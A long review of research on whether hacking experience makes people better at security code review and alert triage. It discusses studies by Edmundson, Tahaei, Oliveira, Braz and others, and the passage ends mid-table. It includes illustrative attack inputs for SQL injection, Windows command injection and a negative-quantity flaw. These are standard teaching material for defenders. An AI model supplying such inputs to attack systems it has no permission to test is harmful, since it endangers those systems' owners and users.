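# Offensive experience and defensive performance: studies of human security expertise

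## The claim that attackers make better defenders, and how it is tested

Computer security is the work of protecting programs, machines and networks from people who have no right to control them. Some of that work is offensive. Penetration testers break into a client's systems with permission, bug hunters look for flaws in other people's software and report them for a reward, and teams compete in hacking contests. They look for vulnerabilities (flaws in software or configuration that an attacker could use) and write exploits (working attacks that use those flaws). Most security work, though, is defensive. Defenders read code for mistakes, watch networks for intruders and repair the weaknesses they find.

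Many people in security believe that offensive experience improves defensive performance. Offensive experience here means practice in finding and exploiting weaknesses, and defensive performance means measured success at recognizing flawed code, hostile programs or intrusions, or at repairing and securing a system. The belief affects how universities teach security, and it now matters to AI developers, who want to know whether a model trained without attack knowledge could still defend systems.

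### Why educators teach attack

An early statement of the idea is Farmer and Venema's *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it* (1993), which urged system administrators to look at their own machines as an intruder would. For example, the seemingly harmless finger service lists a computer's users and their last logins, which an intruder can use to pick out an account that nobody is watching. Farmer and Venema also suggested that administrators attack their own sites and then read the logs to see what a real attack might look like.

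This position was not popular at first. Arce and McGraw (2004), in *Guest Editors’ Introduction*, recall that Silicon Graphics fired Farmer in 1995 over the release of a network scanning tool, and that security vendors opposed a University of Calgary course on malicious software in 2003. By then, however, most researchers agreed that defending a system properly requires a deep and realistic understanding of attacks. Arce and McGraw's best example is the buffer overflow, in which an attacker feeds a program more data than it has set aside memory for, and the excess overwrites an address that controls what the program does next. One early defense placed a marker value beside that address and checked whether the marker had changed, but attackers learned to change the address without changing the marker. They argue that a designer who knows only the simple version of an attack will build a defense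 that stops only that version.

Other arguments are about habits of mind. Hunt, in *Hack yourself first*, observes that developers naturally think about making things work and not about misuse, so they should try to break their own sites. Dornseif, Gärtner and colleagues (2005), in *An Offensive Approach to Teaching Information Security*, wanted students to experience how security systems fail. Lloyd (2026), in *Teaching Students Cybersecurity Attack Methods*, makes the bluntest recent version of the argument, which is that people who are great at attacking a network will also be great at defending it, and that students who have practiced slipping past a firewall will recognize when someone else tries it. Lloyd cites years of investigating intrusions but offers no measurements. The post appeared on a textbook publisher's blog, above an advertisement for an ethical-hacking textbook.

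Kranch (2019), who taught at the United States Military Academy, makes the fullest case in *Why You Should Start with the Offense*. Kranch checked syllabuses, textbooks and lab manuals to see which of 116 core security concepts each style of teaching covers. Defensive teaching covered 110 and offensive teaching 103, with 97 covered by both, although offensive teaching treated more of the shared concepts in depth. Because offensive teaching does not cover more concepts, the argument for starting with attack has to rest on psychology. Kranch argues that students of defense follow checklists and then compete against professional attackers who beat them badly. At one national final, the attackers knocked out at least two of every team's twelve services. Students of attack, Kranch argues, expect to fail often, and small successes keep them going. Kranch may well be right about motivation, but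 the study counted concepts in course materials and did not test whether any student could find a flaw or catch an intruder.

### Why others prefer reviewing and building

Schneier's 2008 essay *The Security Mindset* only partly supports the case for teaching attack, though advocates like to quote it. Schneier holds that people who never think like an attacker will miss most security problems, but adds that they need not exploit the problems they find. His main example is a University of Washington course in which students wrote security reviews of everyday things. One student noticed that a car dealership had returned her car when given only a surname, and she worked out how a thief could use that without trying it herself.

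In *Two Approaches to an Information Security Laboratory*, Näf and Basin (2008) describe a review-based alternative to the familiar contest in which student teams attack each other's systems against the clock. In their course at ETH Zurich, teams of four built systems to the same specification, swapped them along with all passwords and documentation, and then looked for as many weaknesses as they could. Full access makes some flaws much easier to see, such as careless file permissions, poor backup arrangements and errors that depend on the exact timing of two operations. It also lets students find weaknesses that nobody could exploit during a contest, such as an encryption key that is too short but would still take considerable time to break. Näf and Basin recommend the contest format for people who will run live systems and the review format for future developers and architects.

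The Zurich reviewers were free to exploit what they found, so the contrast is not quite between attack and defense. Näf and Basin relied on their own impressions and a survey that 24 of 28 participants answered, and did not compare the skills of students from the two kinds of course. Much of the evidence on this side consists of similar impressions and surveys. In *CyberSecurity Challenges* (2021), a study of security games with 81 participants from industry and 14 from universities, purely defensive challenges got somewhat higher ratings for raising awareness of secure coding than challenges that mixed in attack. These ratings are opinions about learning, and people can enjoy or approve of an exercise without improving their skills.

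*CSEC2017* (JTF, 2017), a curriculum written by a joint task force of computing societies, calls the study of hacking techniques "often a good way" to build defensive skill, but puts the main emphasis on protection.

### Four kinds of knowledge in one small flaw

Part of the disagreement comes from treating "knowing about attacks" as a single thing. Suppose an online shop lets customers look up their orders by name. The program takes whatever the visitor types and pastes it into a query written in SQL, the standard language for asking a database for records:

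```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

Someone who types `Jones` gets the orders of Jones. Someone who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition, so that the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

One always equals one, so the database returns everybody's orders. The name for this attack is SQL injection.

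Recognizing the flaw in code is harder than knowing that the attack exists. In a real program, the visitor's text may pass through several files under several names before it reaches the query, and a reader has to follow it all the way. Writing the exploit requires different knowledge: which characters the site filters out, what the tables are called, and how to get the data back. A programmer can fix the flaw without that knowledge by sending the query and the name to the database separately, so the database treats the name as plain data whatever it contains.

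A programmer who remembers only the trick with the quotation mark might respond by deleting quotation marks from the input. That would protect the search by name but not the search by order number, where a visitor can type `7 OR 1=1` without a quotation mark. Practice in attacking would probably prevent this mistake, and so would knowing the rule about keeping queries and data separate. The dispute is largely about whether knowing such rules can replace practice in attacking.

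Teachers can separate offensive and defensive abilities. *Teaching the Security Mindset With Reference Monitors* describes an assignment in which students first build a defensive program, then attack each other's programs, and then receive an attack that got past their own program.

### The tasks and how to score them

Researchers have mostly measured defensive performance on three tasks. Security code review means reading source code to find vulnerabilities, usually without knowing how many there are. Vulnerability spotting is a narrower task in which participants judge whether a short piece of code, or code flagged by an automatic tool, contains a real flaw. Alert triage means judging whether alerts from a running system indicate real attacks. These alerts can come from an intrusion detection system (IDS), which is software that monitors a network or machine for suspicious events. For example,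 an IDS might flag a request to an online shop that contains `OR '1'='1'`, and an analyst must decide whether it came from an attacker or from the shop's own security team running a test.

In all of these a person can go wrong by missing something real or by reporting something harmless, so one number will not do. Recall is the share of the real flaws or attacks that a person finds. Precision is the share of that person's reports that are real. Take a program with seven flaws and two invented reviewers, and assume that nobody reports the same flaw twice:

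| | Reports | Real flaws found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 5 | 4 | 4/7 = 57% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Reviewer B | 20 | 6 | 6/7 = 86% | 6/20 = 30% |

Researchers will rank B above A if they count only the flaws found, but below A if they count only false alarms. If a colleague needs an hour to check each report, checking A's reports takes five hours and confirms four flaws, while checking B's takes twenty and confirms six. Fifteen more hours for two more flaws is reasonable for a bank's payment system, but an analyst who handled thousands of alerts a day the way B does would overwhelm the people checking the reports. A claim that attackers are "better" at defense therefore has to specify whether they find more flaws or raise fewer false alarms. A rise in recall may reflect only a greater willingness to report.

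### What experience does and does not teach

Studies also need to distinguish general experience, which is years of programming or IT work of any sort, from specific experience, which is practice with the kind of task, tool or flaw under test. Offensive experience often brings specific experience with it, so their effects are hard to separate. If a penetration tester who has exploited hundreds of SQL injection flaws finds them faster than an ordinary programmer does, the reason could be the exploiting or simply having seen so many. A fairer comparison would be with a programmer who has repaired as many.

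Research on expertise gives some reason to expect that the specific kind of experience matters most. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, conclude from their review that superior performance in one domain transfers very little to others. Chess masters recall positions from real games far better than novices do, but lose that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. People also stop improving once their work stops challenging them, however many hours they put in. The lack of transfer is a problem for the idea of a general security mindset, which assumes that skill carries over between domains.

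Time on the job does not guarantee skill even within a domain. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the nature of the task. In Shanteau's survey of occupations, experienced livestock judges, test pilots and accountants performed well, while stockbrokers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Kahneman, known for work on the errors of experts, and Klein, known for work on their successes, had expected to disagree but reached a shared explanation in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They hold that intuitive skill develops only where the situation offers reliable cues and people get long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A nurse in a neonatal ward can learn to sense an infection before the blood test shows it, because the signs are there and the outcome follows soon. Forecasters of distant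 political events have neither reliable cues nor quick feedback. Many professionals are skilled in one part of their job and not in another, and their confidence is a poor guide to which is which. Auditors, for example, may do well with accounts receivable and much less well with signs of fraud.

Much defensive work teaches poorly because feedback comes late or not at all. A reviewer who approves a flawed program may not learn of the mistake for years, if ever, and an analyst who dismisses a real attack as noise may never find out, whereas an attacker sees within seconds whether an exploit works. This fast feedback is perhaps a better argument for attack practice than most of those the educators give. But an attacker needs only one way in and gets no feedback about the other flaws a reviewer would have to find. Contestants also know that a puzzle contains a flaw, which reviewers of ordinary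 code cannot assume.

### Comparing people fairly

The easiest study to run gives the same test to people who already have hacking experience and people who do not. If the hackers score higher, offensive experience is correlated with defensive performance, but it may not be the cause. People who take up hacking may have already been more able or more curious, and those who did badly at it may have given up. Schneier wonders how much of the security mindset is innate, and Larrick and Feiler note that the people who feel encouraged to continue training are often the naturally gifted.

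Selection can also bias a comparison against the trained group. Many companies send employees on anti-phishing courses because they clicked on something they should not have. According to *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a simple comparison of trained and untrained staff then mixes up the effect of the training with the carelessness that led to it, so a useful course could look harmful.

Randomly assigning people to different training deals with this problem because the groups then do not differ systematically beforehand. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a randomized field experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which employees who received game-like phishing training during their normal work became better at detecting phishing than a control group. The same review stresses the choice of comparison, because comparing a new course with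 no course tests whether training helps at all, while comparing it with the existing course tests whether the new design is an improvement. Testing the claim about attackers requires comparing offensive training with defensive training of equal length and quality. Kranch wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet evaluated the difference between the two styles of teaching, but Mink and Greifeneder had already done so in a course experiment, described in *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (2010).

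Random assignment does not help much if the groups are tiny. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose attack training raises scores by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), enough to lift an average student above about 69% of the students without it. With 20 students per group and the conventional 5% threshold for significance, a study would detect that effect only about one time in three. It would need about 64 students per group to reach 80% power. "No significant difference" in a class of 40 is therefore weak evidence that the training makes no difference. A study of that size that did detect the effect would overstate it, because only an observed gap of at least about 0.64 standard deviations would count as significant.

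## General experience in code review and in judging security warnings

If years of ordinary programming already make people good at spotting flaws, attack training has less to add, and some of hackers' skill may come from long experience with code. Findings on the effect of general experience alone differ, partly because researchers gave participants quite different tasks.

### Thirty developers and seven flaws

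Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a site to include the attacker's script in a page, so that it runs in other visitors' browsers. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in, and the site processes it as if the visitor had made it.

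None of the 30 reviewers found all seven flaws. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective, and reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Some of their apparent skill may therefore have been a greater willingness to report possible flaws.

Later work has overstated the result on experience. *API Blindspots* (Oliveira, Lin and colleagues, 2018) cites it as showing that experience does not correlate with success at finding security problems. But a study of 30 people has 80% power to detect a correlation only if it is about 0.5 or larger, a strong relationship for a measure as loose as experience. The study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for experienced developers.

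### Pooling several reviewers

If one reviewer misses flaws, an obvious remedy is to use several. Edmundson and colleagues thought that this need could make manual review expensive and impractical, according to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022). How many reviewers a company would need depends on the chance *p* that a single reviewer finds a given flaw. If reviewers succeed or fail independently of each other, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

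```
chance that at least one finds it = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Suppose each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of finding each of seven flaws. The second column below gives the chance that a team finds one particular flaw, and the third gives the chance that it finds all seven. In the last column, the average reviewer still finds about a third of the flaws, but four are easy (half of reviewers find each one) and three are hard (one in ten reviewers finds each one).

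| Reviewers | One flaw, equal difficulty | All seven, equal difficulty | All seven, four easy and three hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 70% | 9% | 1% |
| 5 | 87% | 37% | 6% |
| 10 | 98% | 88% | 28% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 68% |

Ten reviewers appear to be nearly enough in the third column but far too few in the last. Applying the formula with the average rate fails in the last column because one reviewer's miss suggests that the flaw is hard to find and that the next reviewer will probably miss it too. Shared training has a similar effect. Ten developers who learned web programming from the same course may all overlook the same flaw, so the tenth adds very little. Larger teams also produce more false reports, which someone has to check.

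The idea that more reviewers will find more bugs has a long history in open-source software. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) traces it to Eric Raymond's "Linus' Law", which holds that many eyes make all bugs shallow. The idea has limited support in real projects. Thompson and Wagner's analysis of 3,126 open-source projects, summarized in *SeRe* (2026), found that thorough reviewing was associated with fewer vulnerabilities but the number of reviewers made little difference. Reviewers in such projects can see each other's comments and may assume that somebody else has checked the difficult part, so their reviews are far from independent.

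### Judging warnings from a tool

Many companies use static analysis tools to help developers find flaws. These tools scan code without running it and warn about lines that resemble known mistakes. Companies often leave it to the developers who wrote the code to decide which warnings matter.

In *Static Code Analysis to Detect Software Security Vulnerabilities*, Baca, Petersen and colleagues (2009) tested how well ordinary developers judge security warnings, using a leading tool and real vulnerabilities in an industry experiment. Average developers did not correctly identify the security warnings, and only those with specific kinds of experience did better than chance. Experience with static analysis tools more than doubled the number of correct answers. Developers with both tool and security experience gave almost three times as many.

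If both multiples start from the same baseline, tool experience alone accounts for more than half of the total gain, and adding security experience raises the score by less than 50%. A plausible reason is that regular users of a tool have seen many of its warnings and learned which ones were real. Kahneman and Klein consider this kind of repeated feedback necessary for intuitive skill, and a developer can get it without attacking a system.

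Baca and colleagues could not randomly assign past experience, however. Developers who had used these tools may have worked in more careful teams, or sought the tools out because they already cared about security. The experiment is good evidence that companies should not assign warnings to just any developer, but weaker evidence that a year with the tool would make an average developer good at judging them.

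### A case where years of programming helped

General experience did matter in an online experiment by Tahaei, Vaniea and colleagues (2021), *Security Notifications in Static Analysis Tools*. Each of the 132 participants saw four short pieces of Java code, each with a different vulnerability: SQL injection, a password written into the program, an obsolete encryption method, and an error log that could expose sensitive data. The researchers highlighted the faulty line and asked participants to pick the right fix from four options. They told one group only that the line contained a vulnerability. A second group also read SonarQube's explanation of the vulnerability, and a third read the explanation from SpotBugs.

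Years of software development had a larger effect than either tool's explanation. Compared with people who had at most one year of experience, those with two to five years had 2.4 times the odds of choosing the right fix, and those with six or more had about four times the odds. Tahaei and colleagues describe the experienced developers as four times more likely to be right, but odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the difference in success rates is smaller. For participants without a tool's explanation, their model implies these figures:

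| Years in software development | Chance of choosing the right fix |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | 33% |
| 2–5 | 54% |
| 6–10 | 66% |
| 11–15 | 66% |
| 16 or more | 67% |

Experience thus doubled the success rate, from slightly above the 25% expected from guessing to about two in three, but further experience did not help. Even in this rather easy format, only 22 of the 132 participants got all four answers right.

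Recruitment may explain part of the difference. About half the participants came from popular Java projects on GitHub, and nearly all the others came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies. The GitHub participants were more accurate, but the model that produced these figures did not include recruitment source. If the GitHub participants also had more years of experience, some of the apparent effect of experience may come from other traits of people who contribute to well-known projects.

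Tahaei and colleagues also found that neither years of Java experience nor years of computer security experience predicted the answers better than years of software development. This is weak evidence against the idea that security knowledge is what counts, because only two of the 132 participants worked in security. The task also didn't require participants to find the flaw, which is where security knowledge might help most. Instead, they chose between four versions of a line, which is close to what programmers do every day.

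### When nobody mentions security

Oliveira and colleagues gave participants no such help. They studied "blindspots" in application programming interfaces (APIs), the ready-made functions that a language or library offers programmers. A blindspot is a misunderstanding about such a function that can lead a developer to write insecure code. The 109 participants, 70 professionals and 39 students, each worked through six short Java puzzles, four of which contained a function known to cause blindspots. The invitation described the study as being about how developers interpret code and did not mention security.

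In one puzzle, a web application changes the date on its server by pasting whatever text it receives into a Windows command. Participants had to say what would happen if the program received an arbitrary piece of text. The right answer was that it "might do more than change the date", because someone could send this:

```
10-12-2015 && shutdown /s
```

The server would set its date and then shut down. This is the same mistake as in SQL injection, but with a system command instead of a database query.

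The odds of a correct answer were less than half as high on puzzles with a blindspot as on puzzles without one. Yet participants rated both kinds about equally difficult and were about equally confident in their answers. Years of programming, technical knowledge and skill in Java did not predict who did well on the blindspot puzzles.

The estimate for years of programming is too imprecise to show much. The odds ratio was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.45, so the data are compatible with experience cutting the odds of success by 85% or more than quadrupling them. The interval also includes the benefit that Tahaei and colleagues found, although the two studies measured years differently. The intervals for technical knowledge (0.72 to 1.19) and Java skill (0.85 to 1.45) are much narrower, but participants rated themselves on both. The subtitle of Oliveira and colleagues'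 paper, "Why Experienced Developers Write Vulnerable Code", is a strong claim to base on participants whose average age was under 27 and who read code but did not write any.

A higher score on openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination, did predict better performance on the blindspot puzzles. If hackers were more curious than other developers to begin with, that alone could give them an advantage.

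In *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, Brun, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in Python with a new group of 129 developers and 22 new APIs. Blindspots again made it harder for developers to reason correctly about the code. The researchers concluded that experience and education alone do not overcome the problem and that developers need tools. Their conclusion leaves open the possibility that experience reduces mistakes.

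### Reviewers on a real project

Experiments use short tasks and strangers' code, but Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied review records from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, where colleagues must review every change. They used a case-control design, a method from medicine in which researchers take two groups with different outcomes and look back for other differences between them. From 404,878 review requests, they identified 516 reviews that had caught a security flaw. They also traced flaws discovered later to the changes that had introduced them, and found 374 reviews that had missed those flaws.

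Reviewers who had done more reviews were less likely to catch the flaw. The odds ratio was 0.99 for each additional review, a small effect that adds up because reviewers had done anywhere from zero to several hundred. Reviews were more likely to succeed when the reviewer had done a larger share of the earlier reviews of the same file, or when the reviewer and the author had often reviewed each other's work. On this project, such situated knowledge (knowledge of the particular program or network one is defending) seems to have helped more than long experience of reviewing in general. The number of reviewers had no significant effect, as in Thompson and Wagner's much larger sample.

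Paul and colleagues suggest that busy reviewers get tired or hurry, or that finding security flaws takes special skills that ordinary reviews do not develop. The last explanation fits a study by Di Biase and colleagues, which *SeRe* also cites, where only 1% of review comments in the related Chromium project dealt with security. A reviewer there could go through hundreds of changes and get very little practice at finding security flaws.

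I would not conclude from this that reviewing makes people worse, though.

 

Senior reviewers may get the harder changes. On Chromium OS, detection varied greatly with the type of flaw. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of known dangerous functions, which are easy to spot on a single line, but missed 72 of 81 failures to check input properly, a group that includes SQL injection. The statistical model accounted for file complexity and the number of directories a change touched, but not for the type of flaw. If experienced people reviewed more of the code where input handling goes wrong, their record would look poor even if they were good reviewers.

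### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the studies probably comes from differences in their tasks. Experience helped with repairing a line that someone else had marked, which is mostly programming. Finding the flaw requires a search, and in the blindspot puzzles participants also had to think of security without being prompted. A developer who knows that pasted text can carry a command may still not think of it when the question seems to be about dates.

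Years are also a poor measure of experience. In the data from Tahaei and colleagues, all the improvement came in roughly the first six years. A study comparing developers with six and sixteen years of experience would therefore find no effect, even though experience had mattered a great deal earlier. The professionals in the blindspot experiment had programmed for 6.3 years on average and the students for 5.8, so many of them may already have been near the point where improvement stops. The Chromium OS data have a similar problem because they come from a single project and contain nothing about reviewers' work elsewhere.

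Studies of people writing code are as mixed as those of people reading it. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes an experiment by Acar and colleagues in which security differed with self-reported years of experience among 307 GitHub users, and another by Naiakshina and colleagues in which years of Java experience made no significant difference to how securely people stored passwords. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which studied developers working with AI assistants, reports that experience did not separate those who noticed unstated security problems from those who missed them. However, only two participants noticed any, one more senior than the other, which is too few to support a conclusion about experience.

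So far, specific experience has helped more consistently than general experience. It helped developers judge tool warnings in the experiment by Baca and colleagues and review familiar files on Chromium OS. In *Less is More* (2022), one of the review experiments by Braz and colleagues, developers whose work involved more security practice were more likely to notice an outdated cryptographic function. But "security experience" in these studies could mean handling incidents, designing a login system or breaking into one, so the results cannot separate the effects of practice in attacking from those of practice in repairing.

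## Reviewers who are shown or told about an attack

Some developers may spot a flaw because they remember the attack from a textbook, while others miss it because they aren't thinking about security. If memory and attention explain most of the differences between reviewers, hacking practice is only one of several ways to gain what a good reviewer needs. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested both explanations in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, an online experiment with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience.

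### One kind of mistake, two flaws

Improper input validation means that a program uses outside input without making sure it is safe to use. SQL injection is the best-known result, and it is still common. MITRE, a research organization that keeps a public catalog of software weaknesses, ranks it second in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

Participants reviewed about 140 lines of new Java code for managing employees' vacations. Random assignment gave 80 of them a version that pasted an employee's ID into an SQL query. The other 66 got a version that accepted a whole number without checking its limits, so that a user could gain something by entering a negative one. Suppose, for example, that a vacation program updates an employee's balance like this:

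```
daysLeft = daysLeft - daysRequested
```

An employee with 20 days left who requests −5 days ends up with 25. This flaw and SQL injection both come from trusting the input, but only the SQL injection attack is famous, thanks to textbooks and even a popular web comic.

The researchers did not mention security before the first review. Afterwards they asked participants about their security knowledge and habits, then told them the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what type. Participants who had not found it could look again.

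| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 of the other 28 (46%) | 7 of the other 52 (13%) |
| Found it in either review | 65 (81%) | 21 (32%) |

These percentages come from the paper's counts, which do not match the 18% and 40% that its text gives for the quantity flaw. Braz and colleagues also say SQL injection was seven times more likely to be found, but seven is the odds ratio. The success rate in the first review was only about three times as high.

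Both versions also contained an ordinary programming bug, which the two groups found about equally often (49% and 56%), so carelessness does not explain the gap. But the other two flaws differ in how they appear in the code as well as in fame. The SQL query is a suspicious line that a reader can point to, whereas the quantity flaw is a missing check, and the reader has to work out what a negative number would do. Specialists know about the quantity flaw too. It has its own catalog entry, MITRE's *CWE-1284*, and the text of that entry in the vulnerability database GCVE includes a shop that multiplies a price of 20 by whatever quantity the customer enters, so an order for −3 items would come to −60. Because the experiment used only one flaw of each kind, it cannot separate the effect of an attack's fame from the effect of how the flaw looks in the code.

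It is also unclear whether the successful reviewers pictured the attack or remembered only the rule against pasting text into queries, since they could have found the flaw as easily either way. In their explanations, participants most often said that the flaw was common and easy to notice (18 mentions), that they had experience with it (13) or that they knew about it (9). Their experience sometimes included exploiting it, but one participant just knew that SQL injection ranked high on a well-known list of web risks.

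### What the warning changed

Many participants missed the SQL injection because they weren't paying attention to security. Nearly half of those who had overlooked it found it once they knew there was something to find, and the most common explanation was that they had needed a reminder to think about security. One had been looking mainly for good programming practices. The reminder helped much less with the quantity flaw, which 45 of the 66 participants never found. Some said they had not paid enough attention or lacked the knowledge, and eight had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

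The experiment had no group that reviewed the code a second time without a warning, so some of the improvement could come from rereading. Rereading probably did little, because nobody who looked again reported the ordinary bug for the first time. However, people hunting for a vulnerability may not have mentioned it. The warning may also have made participants readier to report what they had already seen. Three answers about SQL injection came from people who had noticed it in the first review but had not been sure it was a problem. Braz and colleagues scored only whether participants found the planted flaw, so a rise in false alarms would not have appeared in the results.

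### Which backgrounds helped

Braz and colleagues also built a statistical model of the first review, with 24 variables covering the type of flaw, the review itself and the participants' backgrounds. Apart from the type of flaw, two variables were significant. Participants who said they actively considered vulnerabilities when writing code did better, with about 2.9 times the odds of success for each step up the answer scale. Participants who had reviewed code more often in the past year also did better, with about 2.6 times the odds per step. Years of professional development, security courses and experience with security incidents had no significant effect.

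The model has too many variables for the data. Only 66 people found their flaw in the first review, fewer than three successes per variable, and estimates from such a model can change a lot if a few participants are different. The interval for security courses runs from about 0.4 to 4.2 times the odds. When the researchers looked at the SQL injection group alone, people who had taken courses, knew about vulnerabilities or kept up with security news were more likely to have found the flaw.

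Security awareness while coding also predicted success with one of the two flaws in the team's next experiment. How often participants reviewed code did not, and on Chromium OS the reviewers who had done more reviews had performed slightly worse. The awareness result is weaker because participants rated themselves after the review, so those who had just reported an SQL injection may have rated their awareness higher. In the later experiment, participants had also learned where the flaws were before they rated themselves.

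### Asking for a security review

That later experiment, *Less is More*, gives much better evidence about attention because it assigned participants their instructions at random. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java code that registered users for a web service. The code had two flaws. It wrote the user's details, including password data, to a log file when a registration failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated function so fast to compute that an attacker can test huge numbers of guesses.

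One group received no special instructions. A second learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the same instructions as the second, plus a checklist. The researchers adapted the longer checklist's 22 questions from a 78-item list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. The shorter checklist had seven questions, all relevant to the code under review.

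| Instructions | Participants | Found the log leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Eight of the 33 participants without security instructions (24%) found at least one flaw, compared with 84 of the other 117 (72%). A sentence or two of instruction tripled the success rate, though it taught participants almost nothing about security. Many of the participants without instructions must therefore have known enough to find a flaw but not used that knowledge.

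In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect when they asked freelancers to review code that stored passwords. Almost half wanted to release the insecure code, but prompting half the participants to think about security significantly raised their awareness of it. In *Replication*, an earlier password study by Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) in which freelancers wrote code, 15 of 22 prompted participants submitted secure code, compared with 5 of 21 without a prompt.

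The checklists added little or nothing to the instruction. A reminder to check the encryption method does little for someone who does not know that MD5 is broken, and one participant with a checklist thought MD5 was a good choice. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 called it helpful, but ten said they could have found the flaws without it. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. For either checklist and either flaw, the results are compatible with a checklist cutting the odds of success by more than half or tripling them.

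These results complicate any comparison between hackers and ordinary developers. If both groups review code without instructions, the hackers may do better only because they look for security flaws out of habit, and a manager could get ordinary developers to look for them too by asking for a security review. Researchers have to tell both groups what to look for if they want to compare their skill fairly.

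### Why reviewers do not look

Developers do not generally think security is unimportant. For *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli surveyed 182 code reviewers. When first asked what kinds of issues they focus on, only nine mentioned security, but once the questions turned to vulnerabilities, 111 said they always considered security during reviews. Some probably gave the answer they thought they should, but the instruction experiments suggest another reason for the difference, which is that people who care about security can still fail to think of it while checking whether code works.

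Many reviewers also assume that somebody else has taken care of security. Seven of the ten developers Braz and Bacchelli interviewed left it to another team or another part of the system. One front-end developer thought it was more a matter for back-end developers. Another developer spent about three seconds on security because the code was for internal use. Employers do little to change such habits. Sixty-nine percent of survey respondents said their company or project expected developers to ensure security in reviews, but only 24% felt they got any recognition for doing so.

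### Would attackers have found the unfamiliar flaw?

Memory and attention do not explain much of the failure to find the quantity flaw, since most reviewers missed it even after the warning. Attack practice might have helped. People who test systems for a living get used to entering values the designer did not expect, including negative numbers. They might have tried a negative quantity in their heads where other reviewers saw only a subtraction. They might also have been better at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

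One result slightly supports this idea. Braz and colleagues compared eight measures of security practice with success on the quantity flaw in the first review, and the only significant association was with how often participants had found dynamic analysis tools helpful (p = 0.02). These tools test a program while it runs, often by sending it unexpected input, which is close to what an attacker does. But eight independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about a third of the time even if none of the measures mattered. Developers also run these tools on their own programs without ever attacking anyone else's.

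In ten answers, people who found the quantity flaw instead credited review habits such as checking user input. One participant wrote, "I always consider function inputs and outputs, especially if user-provided." A reviewer can follow this defensive rule without having a particular attack in mind. However, people can be wrong about why they succeeded, and some may have picked up the habit by attacking.

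People interested in hacking may also think of only a few kinds of attack. In *Measuring Developers' Web Security Awareness from Attack and Defense Perspectives*, Sahin, Ünlü and colleagues set up a small website for a hacking contest at a software company and silently recorded which of 17 types of attack people tried. The 82 participants were security enthusiasts who had volunteered. Before first pressing the site's "give up" button, 55% had tried cross-site scripting and 43% SQL injection, but only 19% had tried to bypass checks that run in the visitor's browser, and 1% had tried cross-site request forgery. Like the reviewers, the enthusiasts mostly thought of well-known attacks. But they may have had far less practice than professional testers, and attacking a website is a different task from reading code. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether developers would benefit more from offensive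 or defensive training.

The experiments by Braz and colleagues cannot show whether attack practice helps reviewers, because they included almost no attackers. In the 2021 experiment, the 126 employed participants included one penetration tester and one bug hunter, and none of the background variables measured practice in attacking. The closest variable, experience with security incidents, could equally mean having been the victim of one. Even if attack practice doubled the first-review success rate on the quantity flaw from 21% to 42%, a study would need about 75 people with such practice and 75 without it to have 80% power to detect the difference. Both groups would have to know the rule about checking input and know that they were looking for security flaws. If attack practice teaches people to spot flaws that no textbook has shown them, the attackers' lead should then be larger on the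 quantity flaw than on SQL injection.

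## Security experts and novices judging network alerts

Analysts in a security operations center, the team that monitors an organization's networks, look for signs of an attack already under way, whereas code reviewers look for flaws before anyone has exploited them. Lloyd's claim that good attackers make good defenders was about analysts' work. Experiments with analysts are rare, and readers can easily misinterpret the results if they don't account for how seldom attacks happen.

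### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a network produces 10,000 events in a day, of which 10 are malicious. An intrusion detection system flags 90% of the malicious events and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990), so only about 8% of its alerts point to a real attack. This percentage is low because the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious, is only 0.1%. The table shows what would change the result.

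| Malicious events in 10,000 | Recall | Harmless events flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
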